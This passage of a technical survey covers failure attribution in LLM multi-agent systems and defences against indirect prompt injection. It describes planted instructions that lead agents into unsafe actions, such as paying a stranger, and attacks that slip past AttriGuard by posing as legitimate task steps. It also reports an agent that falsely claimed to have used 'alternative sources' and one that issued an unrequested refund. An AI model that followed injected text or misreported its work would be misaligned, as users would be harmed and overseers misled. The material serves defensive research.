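In EMFA, a language model first maps which steps used information from which others. EMFA then starts at the step where the failure becomes visible. In the ticket run this is step 8, where the Planner reports a booking that does not meet the request. EMFA follows the links backwards from this report to the purchase, then to the Planner's instruction, the choice of train and the Searcher's list. The model then goes through the same steps in the order they happened and marks where an error enters, spreads, changes or gets corrected. Step 2 would count as a source, and steps 3, 5 and 7 as carriers.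 EMFA excludes the timeout at step 6 because the Buyer recovered from it.

This would miss failures caused by loops, in which agents keep pursuing the same goal without progress, so EMFA also searches for those. The two searches produce up to four candidates. For each one, the model judges whether a small correction would have prevented the failure. It then chooses among the candidates.

With GPT-4o and no access to the correct answers, EMFA found the right step in 50.0% of the CaptainAgent logs and 32.8% of the Magentic-One logs. Without the search for loops, its accuracy on the CaptainAgent logs fell to 33.3%. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also maps how steps influence each other, and reaches 55.2% and 29.3% with Opus 5, compared with 42.4% and 25.9% when the same model goes step by step. The map therefore seems to help even a strong model.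 The more recent *CoLFA* (2026) also starts from the final result, and links steps through the handoffs between agents.

Small differences between these methods are weak evidence that one is better than another. EMFA's lead over the previous best method on the Magentic-One logs is 3.45 percentage points, or two logs out of 58. Some of that lead may come from EMFA's built-in rules for dividing blame, for instance between the agent that wrote a plan and the agent that carried it out, because these rules may match the annotators' habits.

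*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports accuracy as the gain over a baseline that uses only a step's position in the log. If the labelled step tends to fall in the same part of the log, a method can score well by learning that position and nothing about what went wrong. The same problem may affect Zheng and colleagues' results from probes trained on the internal activity of small open models. Qwen2.5-7B named the right step in at most 14% of the CaptainAgent logs with any of the prompts tried, while a probe reading its activity found the step in 48%. The team concludes that the model's activity holds more information about the failure than its answers show. But the probe was trained on labelled runs and the prompted model was not, so the probe may have partly learned where labels usually fall.

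Models trained on labelled failures also do poorly on failures from other collections. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with fewer than 10 million parameters that found the right step in 63% of test runs from the same collection as its training data, but in only 20% of the Who&When runs. The model's scores for each step and agent were more useful as input to a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Adding them to the larger model's prompt raised its accuracy on Who&When from 22% to 43%.

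Teams remain harder to diagnose than single agents. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) reports that attribution is nearly saturated on the single-agent runs in Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, and therefore tests only on that benchmark's 1,750 text runs by teams.

### What the logs left out

A Who&When log records what each agent wrote, but not what it was given to read. In the ticket run, the Planner's message at step 1 does not mention a direct train, and the log does not show whether the Searcher also received the user's request. If it did, the Searcher should have known to report the number of changes; if it received only the Planner's message, it had no reason to, and the Planner is to blame.

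*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this kind of gap prevents a reliable diagnosis in at least 21% of the Who&When runs. The paper's own benchmark, TraceElephant, records the full input to every model query, including the agent's instructions and the part of the history it could see. It also records the results of tool calls and the team's configuration and code. The researchers placed a program between the agents and the model to copy every request and response.

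TraceElephant has 220 failed runs: 85 from CaptainAgent, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. For SWE-Agent, the task is to find the responsible module instead of the responsible agent. Each run comes with an environment in which researchers can rerun it.

The benchmark also defines the failure step differently. It is the earliest step after which failure is inevitable:

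t* = the smallest t such that every feasible continuation after step t fails

In the ticket run, the Searcher's omission at step 2 does not yet make failure inevitable, because the Checker is supposed to catch such mistakes. The Checker misses the problem at step 4, so TraceElephant would attribute the failure to the Checker. Who&When would attribute it to the Searcher, because correcting step 2 could already have saved the run. A method that answers "Searcher, step 2" would therefore be right on Who&When and wrong on TraceElephant for the same run.

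Taken literally, TraceElephant's definition would often pick a step that is too late. The Planner could still have noticed the problem at step 5, and nothing was final until the Buyer paid at step 7. The annotators avoid this by considering each agent's role and treating a mistake as recoverable until the agent responsible for catching it fails to do so. This rule is sensible for a team with a checker but gives less guidance when no agent has that job. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) describes another benchmark, Failure as a Process, that separately labels the decisive error, the point of no return and the first visible sign of failure.

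To measure the effect of complete records, Chen, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same runs with different parts removed. GPT-4o worked as an agent that could open individual steps, and it knew the correct answer to the task:

| What the model could read | Right agent | Right step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete record | 66% | 30% |
| Without the description of the team and task | 57% | 23% |
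| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The 76% improvement that the paper reports is the relative increase from 17% to 30%. In absolute terms, the complete record led to a correct diagnosis of the step in about 13 more runs per 100. The inputs mattered more than the description of the team, as the ticket example suggests.

Even when everything was logged, GPT-4o missed the step that caused the failure in 70% of the runs. Early errors were the hardest to find. In Magentic-One runs, it found 8% of the errors in the first third of the log and 52% of those in the last third. Stronger models also have trouble with very large logs. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026), Opus 4.8 became less accurate as the logs grew on the three benchmarks with the largest logs.

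### Testing a diagnosis by running the team again

As with critical errors, a log alone cannot show whether a correction would have saved the run. If the Searcher had reported the number of changes, the Planner might have picked the direct train, or it might still have picked the cheaper one, since its own message never mentioned a direct train. The Who&When annotators relied on their judgement, and so does the model that makes the final check in EMFA. A high score on the benchmark therefore shows agreement with experts, who may be wrong about what would have happened.

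Ma and colleagues treat a diagnosis from the log as an untested hypothesis. Their system, DoVer (short for "do-then-verify"), first splits the log wherever the team made a new plan, because each attempt can fail for its own reason. For each attempt, a language model proposes a faulty step and a correction, which can be a revised plan or a clearer instruction from the Orchestrator to another agent. DoVer then restores the team's state just before that step, makes the change and lets the agents continue. It does this three times and sorts the diagnosis into one of four groups:

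- validated, if at least two of the three runs succeed;
- partially validated, if fewer than two succeed, but in at least two the agents carry out the correction and get more than 20% further through the task's milestones;
- refuted, if the agents carry out the correction in at least two runs without getting that much further;
- inconclusive in all other cases, usually because the agents did not follow the new instruction.

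The logs published with Who&When do not contain enough information to restore a run, so the team ran Magentic-One on the same questions again and collected new failures. It added easier questions from GAIA's first level:

| Questions | Corrections tested | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AssistantBench | 72 | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 99 | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
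| GAIA, level 1 | 63 | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |

On the Who&When questions, most tests were inconclusive. In one case, DoVer told WebSurfer to jump to the bottom of an article, but WebSurfer could only scroll one page at a time and never got there. After the researchers gave WebSurfer a tool for jumping to the bottom and improved its handling of PDF files, DoVer solved three cases that had been inconclusive. Refuted diagnoses are also useful. In a question about train passengers, the model attributed the failure to WebSurfer not finding a file, but WebSurfer had already opened it. DoVer told WebSurfer to open the file, WebSurfer did, and the team still failed.

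A validated diagnosis is weaker evidence than the word "validated" implies. Ma and colleagues compare the corrected runs with the original failure, not with several uncorrected runs from the same point. If a team would succeed 40% of the time from that point anyway, there is a 35% chance that at least two of three runs will succeed even when the correction does nothing. The correction may also give the team help it would not normally have. Adding unchanged reruns, as in *Causal Agent Replay*, would deal with the first problem.

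DoVer may also reject a diagnosis that Who&When's definition would accept. The definition assumes that the later steps adjust to be correct, while DoVer lets the agents make new mistakes, such as the Planner ignoring the changes that the Searcher reports. DoVer's approach is probably more useful to a developer, since it shows whether the repair works with the agents as they are.

Chen, Wang and colleagues avoid some of this uncertainty by watching only the three steps after a correction, because they found that longer reruns brought in too much unrelated variation. This check raised the share of correctly identified steps in TraceElephant from 30.3% to 33.3%, about seven more runs out of 220. It can show that a correction changes the team's behaviour for a few steps, but not that the team would have completed the task.

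### When several answers are defensible

Ma and colleagues also reviewed the labels for the 29 GAIA runs in the Magentic-One part of Who&When and found 14 of them uncertain, some for more than one reason. In nine, the agents had made several attempts, each with its own error. In five, the failure could be blamed on either of two agents. In one of these, the Orchestrator told WebSurfer to click on a control that did not exist, and WebSurfer clicked on an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step.

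*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Yeonjun In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that, for many failures, the question of which step was at fault has no single right answer. Whether a step is a mistake depends on what the person judging it thinks the team should have done. An expert who expects the team to search the web first will blame a different step from one who would accept starting with code.

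To test this, three experts independently read 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought had led to the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. The researchers therefore rank the steps by how many experts marked them. They then run a model three times, rank the steps by how often it names each one, and score the model on how closely its ranking matches the experts' ranking.

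The score, called nDCG, gives more weight to the top of the list. It divides the model's total by the total for a perfect ranking, where each total is

DCG = Σ gainᵣ / log₂(r + 1)

and gainᵣ is higher when more experts marked the step in position r. Suppose all three experts mark step 2 of the ticket run, two mark step 4 and one marks step 1. A model that ranks them 4, 2, 1 gets 2/1 + 3/1.58 + 1/2 = 4.39, with the number of experts as the gain. A perfect ranking gets 4.76, so the model's score is 0.92. If step 2 were the only right answer, the same model would get zero.

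On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on Magentic-One runs and 0.79 on CaptainAgent runs, while random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31. These scores cover the top five steps and use a version of the gain that rewards agreement more strongly. The researchers conclude that models did poorly on earlier benchmarks because those benchmarks assumed a single cause, not because the models lacked ability.

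That conclusion is too strong. Their experts marked every step that contributed to the failure, while the Who&When annotators marked only the decisive one. If one expert marks steps 2, 3 and 4 and another marks only step 2, they disagree about two steps, but both might call step 2 decisive. When the TraceElephant annotators had to choose a single step, they agreed reasonably well before any discussion, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The ranking score is also more lenient than accuracy, so a high score does not show that a model can find the decisive step.

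Ma and colleagues' review gives a better idea of how much the labels matter. GPT-5 found the labelled step in 7% of the 14 runs with uncertain labels and 53% of the 15 with clear ones. The gap may be inflated, because the researchers identified the uncertain labels by comparing them with the models' answers. Still, a score that mixes both kinds of run probably underestimates GPT-5, though it also missed the step in almost half of the clear runs.

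Sometimes people disagree because more than one correction could have prevented the failure, not because their standards differ. Correcting either the Searcher or the Checker could have saved Ana's booking. Ma and colleagues found real failures that any of several corrections could repair. Who&When's formula allows for this by taking the earliest one, which gives every run one answer but may not show the best place for a repair. A developer might prefer to fix the Checker, since a better Checker would also catch other agents' mistakes. According to *DeFA* (2026), Who&When Pro accepts several answers for some of its runs.

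Another way to avoid disputed labels is to cause the failure deliberately. *VERSE* (2026) takes runs that succeeded, plants a single fault in each and replays them. Of 3,868 planted faults, 1,382 (about 36%) made the run fail. A model then read the failed runs. Its first guess about which part of the agent's software contained the fault was right 62% of the time, and it was much better at recognising the kind of failure than at locating it. Planting two faults at once made 81% of the runs fail, more than either fault did alone. In such a run there may be no single step to blame, even though both faults are known.

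## Measuring which earlier message led to an action

Qian and colleagues use a customer service example to show what failure attribution misses. A customer asks an online shop's agent for news of a late parcel, and the agent refunds the order. The agent's memory contains a note that earlier refunds earned high ratings. The refund goes through, the customer is probably pleased, and the log contains no error, so there is no failed run to diagnose, even though the shop has paid a refund that nobody requested.

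Their method therefore starts from an action instead of a failure, and measures which earlier parts of the run made that action more likely. The first stage does this for whole components, and the second does it for the sentences inside them.

### Revealing the run in order

Qian and colleagues first put only the opening component in the prompt and compute the log-probability of the final action a. They then add the components one at a time, in their original order, and compute it again after each addition:

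ψᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ)

gᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁

The second quantity, the temporal gain, is the change that component Cᵢ made when it arrived. With invented numbers, the refund run might look like this:

| Component | Probability of the refund once revealed | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Standing instructions | 0.01 | – |
| 2. Customer asks about the late parcel | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| 3. Tracking result: arrives tomorrow | 0.01 | −0.69 |
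| 4. Retrieved memory | 0.40 | 3.69 |
| 5. Written reasoning: a refund would please the customer | 0.80 | 0.69 |

The memory has by far the largest gain. The tracking result has a negative gain, because a parcel that arrives tomorrow is a reason not to refund it. The gains sum to 4.38, which is the total increase in log-probability when the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.80.

Leave-one-out, the removal test from the train booking example, would give the memory a low score here too, because the recommendation to refund would still be in the written reasoning. The temporal gain avoids this problem by scoring the memory before the reasoning is in the prompt.

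### From the component to the sentence

The second stage takes a component with a high gain and splits it into sentences. The prompt now ends with that component. For each sentence s, Qian and colleagues compute two scores:

drop(s) = log p(a | prompt) − log p(a | prompt without s)

hold(s) = log p(a | s alone) − log p(a | prompt)

The drop is high if the action needed the sentence. The hold is high if the sentence is nearly enough to produce the action by itself, and it is usually negative, because one sentence rarely supports an action as well as the full prompt does. The final score is the sum of the two. Suppose the shop agent's memory has three sentences, and the refund has a probability of 0.40 with all of them in place (the numbers are again invented):

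| Sentence | Probability without it | Probability with it alone | Drop | Hold | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| This customer prefers email. | 0.40 | 0.002 | 0.00 | −5.30 | −5.30 |
| Refunding a late order last month earned five stars. | 0.03 | 0.20 | 2.59 | −0.69 | 1.90 |
| Most late parcels arrive within two days. | 0.44 | 0.005 | −0.10 | −4.38 | −4.48 |

The term for the full prompt appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels in the sum:

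score(s) = log p(a | s alone) − log p(a | prompt without s)

The score compares how likely the action is when the prompt contains only this sentence with how likely it is when the prompt contains everything else. The first case is rather artificial, because the model has to predict a refund from a single line about ratings, with no customer and no list of tools.

### Eight runs and five annotators

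Qian and colleagues tried the method on eight runs of an agent built on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They computed the scores with the same model, so they did not need a substitute model.

In one run, the agent was a family's financial adviser, instructed to be extremely frugal. The user ignored its advice to look for a cheaper laptop, bought an expensive one, and later reported that the laptop had saved money and brought in extra income. When the user then asked about a $1,000 office chair, the agent recommended buying it. The report about the laptop had the highest gain, and its highest-ranked sentence was about earning $800 with the laptop.

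The team suggests that the agent generalised too broadly from one success. The scores fit that explanation, but they would also fit one in which the agent took the report as a sign that this user likes expensive equipment.

In another run, the method's result conflicted with the agent's account of what it had done. A user asked for a training manual based on a certain report and described the report's three main ideas. The agent could not find the report, claimed to have used "alternative sources" and wrote the manual anyway. The user's request had the highest gain of any component, which suggests that the agent had expanded the user's description into a manual.

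The component with the highest gain is not always the original cause. In a third run, an agent playing a tough fitness coach recommended gentle exercises to a user who had hurt a knee doing squats. The agent's own earlier reply, in which it switched to a safer plan, had a higher gain than the injury report that prompted it. A developer could trace the cause further back by running the method again with that reply as the action to explain.

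To score the second stage, five annotators independently marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action. Only sentences that all five had marked counted as correct. The combined drop and hold score ranked a correct sentence first in 0.9375 of cases, compared with 0.8125 for leave-one-out. These figures equal 15/16 and 13/16, so the gap is probably two results out of sixteen. Requiring all five annotators to agree also leaves mostly the obvious sentences. The paper has no such score for the first stage, which is the newer part of the method and has to search the whole run.

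A third method, ContextCite (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), also scored 0.81. It deletes many random sets of sentences from the prompt and records the probability of the original response each time. It then fits a linear model that uses the presence or absence of each sentence to predict the log-odds of the response. The fitting sets most of the weights to zero, and the remaining weights serve as the scores. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Leave-one-out takes one pass through the model for the full text and one for each deleted source (*AttriBoT*, 2024), so it would have needed 99 passes for the same text.

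### The same comparison on 1,349 runs

Chen and colleagues compared the temporal gain with leave-one-out on a much larger scale. Their benchmark has 1,351 runs, and they scored 1,349 of them. Some runs come from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. The rest come from Stage and Canary, two parts of the security benchmark Agent3Sigma. Stage has long conversations, and Canary has working tools and files.

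The runs end in three kinds of behaviour. In a task-aligned action, the agent does what the user wanted, sometimes in spite of a planted instruction. The others end in an unsafe action or in a refusal. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled cause first:

| Behaviour | Position of the cause | Runs | Temporal gain | Leave-one-out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task-aligned action | All | 409 | 62% | 37% |
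| | Directly before the action | 117 | 100% | 100% |
| | Further back | 292 | 47% | 12% |
| Unsafe action | All | 531 | 34% | 54% |
| | Directly before the action | 189 | 41% | 85% |
| | Further back | 342 | 30% | 37% |
| Refusal | All | 409 | 15% | 70% |
| | Directly before the refusal | 205 | 18% | 95% |
| | Further back | 204 | 13% | 45% |

The perfect scores in the second row mean little because those runs had only two candidate causes, the standing instructions and the user's request. Excluding those runs, the temporal gain found the cause of a task-aligned action about four times as often as leave-one-out did. For refusals, leave-one-out found the cause more often, by an even larger factor.

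Chen and colleagues say that distance makes the task harder because the steps in between are plausible competing causes, but they do not explain why the ranking of the two methods reverses. They describe task-aligned actions as easier for both methods, although leave-one-out did worst on them. The paper divides the leave-one-out scores, but not the gains, by the length of the action. This cannot explain the reversal, because dividing every score in a run by the same number does not change their order.

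The most likely explanation is that each method favours a different part of the run, though nobody has tested this. The cause of a task-aligned action is usually the user's request, near the start. By the time the agent acts, its own earlier steps have made the goal clear, so deleting the request barely changes the action's probability. But revealing the request raises that probability sharply, because the action was very unlikely before it.

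A refusal often responds to the latest message. Without that message the agent has nothing to refuse, so leave-one-out gives it a high score. The temporal gain may instead be highest for the first user message, which makes almost any reply far more likely than it was with no conversation at all. The ranks fit this explanation. When the cause came directly before the refusal, the temporal gain ranked it first in 18% of runs. The mean reciprocal rank was 0.55, close to the 0.59 it would have been if the cause had ranked second in all the other runs, so it must have ranked second in most of them. A list of the top-ranked components would show whether they were early user messages.

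The exception was unsafe actions in Canary, where the temporal gain was slightly ahead, at 37% to 33%. These actions were also the furthest from their causes on average, which again suggests that leave-one-out depends on the cause being close.

For some unsafe actions, the labels also list which steps spread an attacker's influence and which carried out the action. Leave-one-out's top three components included, on average, 64% to 90% of the steps that carried out the action, depending on the source of the runs, but only 21% to 29% of the steps that spread the influence. An investigator who used only leave-one-out would therefore tend to learn how the agent carried out the action but miss how the attacker led the agent to it. The temporal gain found more of the steps that spread the influence in the Agent3Sigma runs (47% and 63%), but none in AgentDojo.

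### When either of two messages would have been enough

Suppose the shop also has a written guideline that recommends refunds for late parcels, and the agent reads both the guideline and the memory before it acts. The invented probabilities are now:

| In the prompt | Probability of the refund |
| --- | --- |
| Memory and guideline | 0.90 |
| Memory only | 0.88 |
| Guideline only | 0.88 |
| Neither | 0.02 |

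Leave-one-out gives each message a score of 0.02 and so treats both as irrelevant. Removing them together gives 3.81.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often this happens when models answer questions about long documents. Reports often repeat a fact, for instance in a chart and again in the text. The researchers first covered the passage that annotators had marked as the source of an answer, then covered every copy of the same fact. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol kept 94% of its correct answers in the first test and 53% in the second. Across four models, 41% to 56% of correct answers survived the first test but failed the second. Each figure rests on only 25 to 32 answers, to questions the team chose because the fact had a copy.

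Yuan and colleagues separate three claims that such a test might appear to support. The first is that the answer needed this passage, which an investigator can test by covering the passage. The second is that the answer depended on the fact, which they can test by covering every copy of it. The third is that the model read the fact in this passage, which no combination of covered passages can establish. In the refund example, an investigator could show that the agent needed some encouragement to refund, but not whether it had followed the memory or the guideline.

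ContextCite handles copies better in one respect, because a quarter of its random deletions remove both messages, so it can detect the large fall to 0.02. If it fitted all four rows of the table equally, with no penalty on the weights, each message would get a weight of about 3.0. But a linear model assumes that the second message adds as much as the first. With one message in the prompt, it would predict a refund 64% of the time, but the true figure is 88%.

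In Yuan and colleagues' tests, ContextCite split the credit among the copies. The marked passage received about a third of the score it would have had as the only source, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. A developer who reads only the top few results could miss it.

Models can also use what they learned in training. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tests how well attribution methods identify the source of a claim in a model's answer, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67 on six models, and ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model tested. When the researchers removed a passage, the model could often still produce the same claim from another passage or from its training.

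One remedy is to find the copies and remove them together. Yuan and colleagues automated this by having a model extract the fact and look for other passages that establish it. For three models, this closed 78% of the gap between covering one passage and covering every copy annotators had found. For the shop agent, this would mean removing the memory, the guideline and any written reasoning that repeats them.

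Another option is Shapley values, which would give the memory and the guideline 1.90 each, half of the total. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, notes that Causal Agent Replay uses them this way to detect events that duplicate each other or work only in combination. An equal split divides the credit fairly, but it is not evidence that the agent used both messages.

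### Credit that depends on the order of arrival

The temporal gain is high for whichever message came first and close to zero for the other. If the agent retrieves the memory before the guideline, the memory gets ln(0.88/0.02) = 3.78 and the guideline gets 0.02. If it retrieves the guideline first, the scores are reversed, even though the final prompt contains the same two messages and the agent takes the same action.

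The opposite happens when an action needs two facts together. Suppose the guideline allows refunds only for premium customers, and the customer's account shows that she is one. Neither fact has much effect alone, so the one that arrives second gets nearly all the credit. Leave-one-out would give both facts high scores, which would add up to more than the total effect.

Qian and colleagues argue that attribution for agents should respect the order of events, and in an actual run that order is not arbitrary. If the memory alone had already made a refund almost certain, one can reasonably say that the guideline came too late to matter. But the agent acted only after both messages were in the prompt, so it may have relied on the guideline.

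Scoring the exact wording of an action causes another problem. Suppose the refund tool requires a five-digit order number, which first appears in the tracking result. Until then, the model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing it. Revealing the number can add ln 100,000 = 11.5 to the log-probability of the exact tool call, three times the memory's gain. The tracking result would then rank first for supplying a detail, even though the memory supplied the reason for the call. Qian and colleagues suggest comparing the meaning of actions instead of their exact text, but leave this to future work.

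### What agreement with annotators proves

Annotators cannot observe what a model relied on, so they have to judge from the text which passage plausibly led to the action. Suppose the shop agent issues a refund because it tends to choose the first tool on its list. All five annotators would probably still mark the sentence about five-star ratings. A method that correctly identified the tool list would then lose a point, while one that picked the most relevant-sounding sentence would gain one.

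Cohen-Wang and colleagues draw a related distinction between sources that cause a model to make a statement and sources that merely support it. When a model misreads a source and makes a false statement as a result, the misread passage causes the statement but does not support it. Annotators can easily mark support even when the instructions ask for causes, because they can see support but not causation.

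The 0.81 for leave-one-out therefore doesn't simply measure its accuracy. Apart from noise, leave-one-out correctly measures how deleting a sentence changes the model's probabilities. When its first choice differs from the annotators', they may be wrong about the model, or another sentence may be hiding the effect of the one they chose. The combined method's 0.94 shows that it selects sentences people find convincing, which is useful in an explanation but is weak evidence about causes.

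Cohen-Wang and colleagues test methods without annotators. They delete the sentences that a method ranks highest and measure how far the probability of the response falls. They also check whether the method's scores predict the effect of deleting random sets of sentences. With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives on these tests, including methods based on a model's attention or on similarity of meaning. A high score means that a method predicts how the model reacts to missing text, but not how it would react if a sentence's content changed.

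Another way to test an attribution method against a known answer is to plant the cause. When the researchers hid an instruction in a text and the model followed it, ContextCite ranked that instruction first more than 95% of the time. An explicit command is probably much easier to find than an old note about ratings. The most direct check is to change the suspected cause and run the agent again, as researchers have since done for a real incident in which a model attacked a software project.

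The labels also assume that each action has one main cause, but Liu and colleagues let the answer depend on what an auditor asks about the action.

### Checking a tool call before it runs

Agents read web pages, emails and files that outsiders can write to. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants text there that the agent follows as if the user had written it. Two defences from 2026 measure what a proposed tool call depends on and intervene if the call seems to come from such text rather than from the user.

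*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) applies leave-one-out whenever an agent is about to do something consequential, such as sending a message or changing a file. It removes the user's request and each tool result, one at a time, and compares the scores. Suppose the ticket agent proposes to email a traveller's details to a stranger. Removing the user's request lowers the probability of the email from 0.80 to 0.78, a score of 0.03, while removing one web page lowers it from 0.80 to 0.001, a score of 6.68. The page has more influence than the user's request, so CausalArmor flags it.

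A second model then rewrites the flagged page, keeping the relevant facts and leaving out any instructions. CausalArmor also blanks out the reasoning the agent has written since reading the page, and the agent chooses its action again. Without blanking out the reasoning, the average rate of successful attacks rose from 0.3% to 1.8%, because the reasoning could repeat the instruction.

Kim and colleagues tested the defence on AgentDojo with three kinds of planted text. The ranges cover all three:

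| Agent's model | Successful attacks, undefended | Successful attacks, defended | Ordinary tasks completed | Time on ordinary tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7–32% | 0.4–0.6% | 54% → 56% | × 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2–19% | 0–0.5% | 89% → 82% | × 1.27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5–9% | 0–0.1% | 93% → 87% | × 1.22 |

In a harder test, an attacking model followed the conversation and adapted its text. The share of successful attacks on Gemini 3 Pro fell from 89% to 4%, while ordinary tasks took 1.38 times as long. The two stronger models failed on six or seven more of every hundred ordinary tasks, though the paper describes the loss of usefulness as small.

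Because these agents run on closed models, CausalArmor computes the scores with a small open substitute, Gemma 3 12B. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which the leave-one-out scores of large and small models correlated at 0.94. Their own tests show that the substitute is good enough to catch attacks, which only requires identifying whether a web page or the user had more influence on the action. The tests do not show that it would rank the components of an ordinary run as the agent's own model would.

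Redundancy also affects CausalArmor. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could in theory spread the influence over several passages so that no single one stands out. They consider this difficult in practice because some passage usually has to trigger the action, and they suggest testing passages in groups.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) changes all the untrusted text at once, which avoids most of this problem. Each time the agent proposes a tool call, AttriGuard runs the same model again on a modified history. The agent's past actions stay the same, but another model has rewritten the tool results, turning code-like structures into ordinary sentences and commands into reports. For example, "send the invoice" becomes a statement that the text mentions sending an invoice. The rewritten results keep the facts, including details such as order numbers, so the agent's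 model should still propose a legitimate call.

If the second choice does not use the same tool, AttriGuard blocks the call. If it uses the same tool with the same arguments, the call goes ahead. If only the arguments differ, another model judges whether the call still fits the user's request. The agent keeps working from the original text. Running it on the toned-down text alone also stopped the attacks, but reduced the share of ordinary tasks it completed from 71% to 62%.

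On AgentDojo, none of the fixed attacks succeeded against AttriGuard with any of the four models tested. He et al. then gave an automated attacker full knowledge of the defence and up to 200 attempts on each of 61 tasks. With a stricter setting, AttriGuard let through 6.6% of these attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.8% on Llama 3.3 70B. The three strongest other defences let through 30% to 82% on Gemini and 25% to 56% on Llama.

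This protection requires more computation than CausalArmor's because the second choice takes place at every tool call. Under attack, the average time per task rose from 11 to 32 seconds with Gemini and from 14 to 41 seconds with Llama, and Llama used about twice as many tokens. Long tasks also give AttriGuard more chances to block a legitimate call. On travel bookings, which can take up to 18 tool calls, Llama's success on ordinary tasks fell by roughly 20%. He and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm a suspicious call instead of blocking it.

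In all the attacks that got through, the attacker's goal could pass for a step in the user's task, such as looking up more information. The agent might take such a step after only a mild hint, so these attacks still worked after AttriGuard toned the text down. The limit is clearer when a user tells an agent to complete every item on a list that outsiders can edit, a kind of task that He and colleagues excluded from their tests. The user has authorised whatever is on the list, so tracing a harmful action back to the user's request would be correct but would not stop the action.

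## Answering different audit questions about the same action

The methods in the previous section produce one ranking for each action, regardless of what the reader wants to know about it. But an action combines several choices, such as which tool to call and which values to give it, and each may have a different basis. Liu and colleagues' method therefore takes a question in ordinary language along with the history and the action, and its ranking depends on the question.

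One of their examples is an airline's customer-service agent that cancelled a flight. The run comes from *τ²-Bench* (2025), a collection of simulated customer-service tasks:

| Step | Source of the text | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Airline policy | Before any action that updates the booking database, list the details and get an explicit "yes" from the customer. |
| 1–3 | Both | The customer wants to cancel a flight and get a full refund. The agent asks for the user ID and reservation number. |
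| 4 | Customer | Gives both. The reservation number is 3RK2T9. |
| 5–6 | Both | The agent asks for the reason. The customer booked by mistake about ten hours ago. |
| 7 | Agent | Asks the customer to confirm the cancellation of 3RK2T9 and the refund. |
| 8 | Customer | Confirms. |
| 9 | Agent | Cancels 3RK2T9. |

If an auditor asks which policy governed the cancellation, the correct answer in the benchmark is the clause in step 0, followed by steps 7 and 8, where the agent and the customer applied it. If another auditor asks where the reservation number came from, the answer under the same definitions starts at step 4, and steps 7 and 8 matter only because they repeat the number.

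Liu and colleagues define the source, or starting point, as the part of the history where the basis for the aspect in question first takes effect. Intermediate evidence is any later part that carries, changes or applies that basis on the way to the action. Chen and colleagues label only one cause per action. They argue that a list of equal causes would not separate the cause that determined the action from the steps that passed it on, and that annotators would agree less often. Allowing one source per question keeps most of that clarity.

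Even a correct answer may leave the auditor with more to work out. The full clause in *τ²-Bench* lists five kinds of update in brackets, from booking a flight to changing passenger information, but not cancelling. A cancellation does update the database, so the clause probably applies, but an auditor would have to decide that. The clause also doesn't cover who qualifies for a refund. The airline has rules on that too, and in another run the agent refused to refund a basic economy ticket. In this run, the agent cancelled the booking without looking it up, so it had only the customer's word that the booking was ten hours old.

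### Four kinds of question

The benchmark covers four types of question:

| Type | What the auditor wants to know | Example | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy basis | Which rule governed the action | The cancelled flight | The confirmation clause |
| Origin of a parameter | Where a value in a tool call came from | An agent upgrades a reservation to economy class | The message asking for that upgrade |
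| Spread of a failure | How an earlier failure led to the action | An agent searches for a customer by email, finds nobody and tries a second address | The first search |
| Unsafe behaviour | How the agent came to do something harmful | An agent sends money to a stranger | A file with a planted instruction |

In the upgrade example, the customer gave the reservation number eight steps earlier. The source is still the later message, because the auditor asked about the reservation and cabin class together, and no earlier step combines them.

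The planted instruction told the agent to mention the user's music subscription in the payment. The agent searched the user's transactions, found a payment of 50 for Spotify Premium, and sent the stranger the same amount. The search and its result are intermediate evidence for the question about unsafe behaviour. An auditor who asked only where the amount came from would instead need the transaction list as the source.

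Some labels are debatable. In the email example, the customer gave the wrong address one step before the failed search, and an auditor could reasonably start there.

### From a question to a ranking

The method builds on contrastive explanation, which explains why a model produced one output instead of another. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) give the example of GPT-2, an early language model, completing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary methods usually point to the last word, "from", which explains the "-ing" but not the choice of verb. A contrastive explanation of why the model wrote "barking" instead of "crying" highlights "dog", and one that compares "barking" with "walking" highlights "stop".

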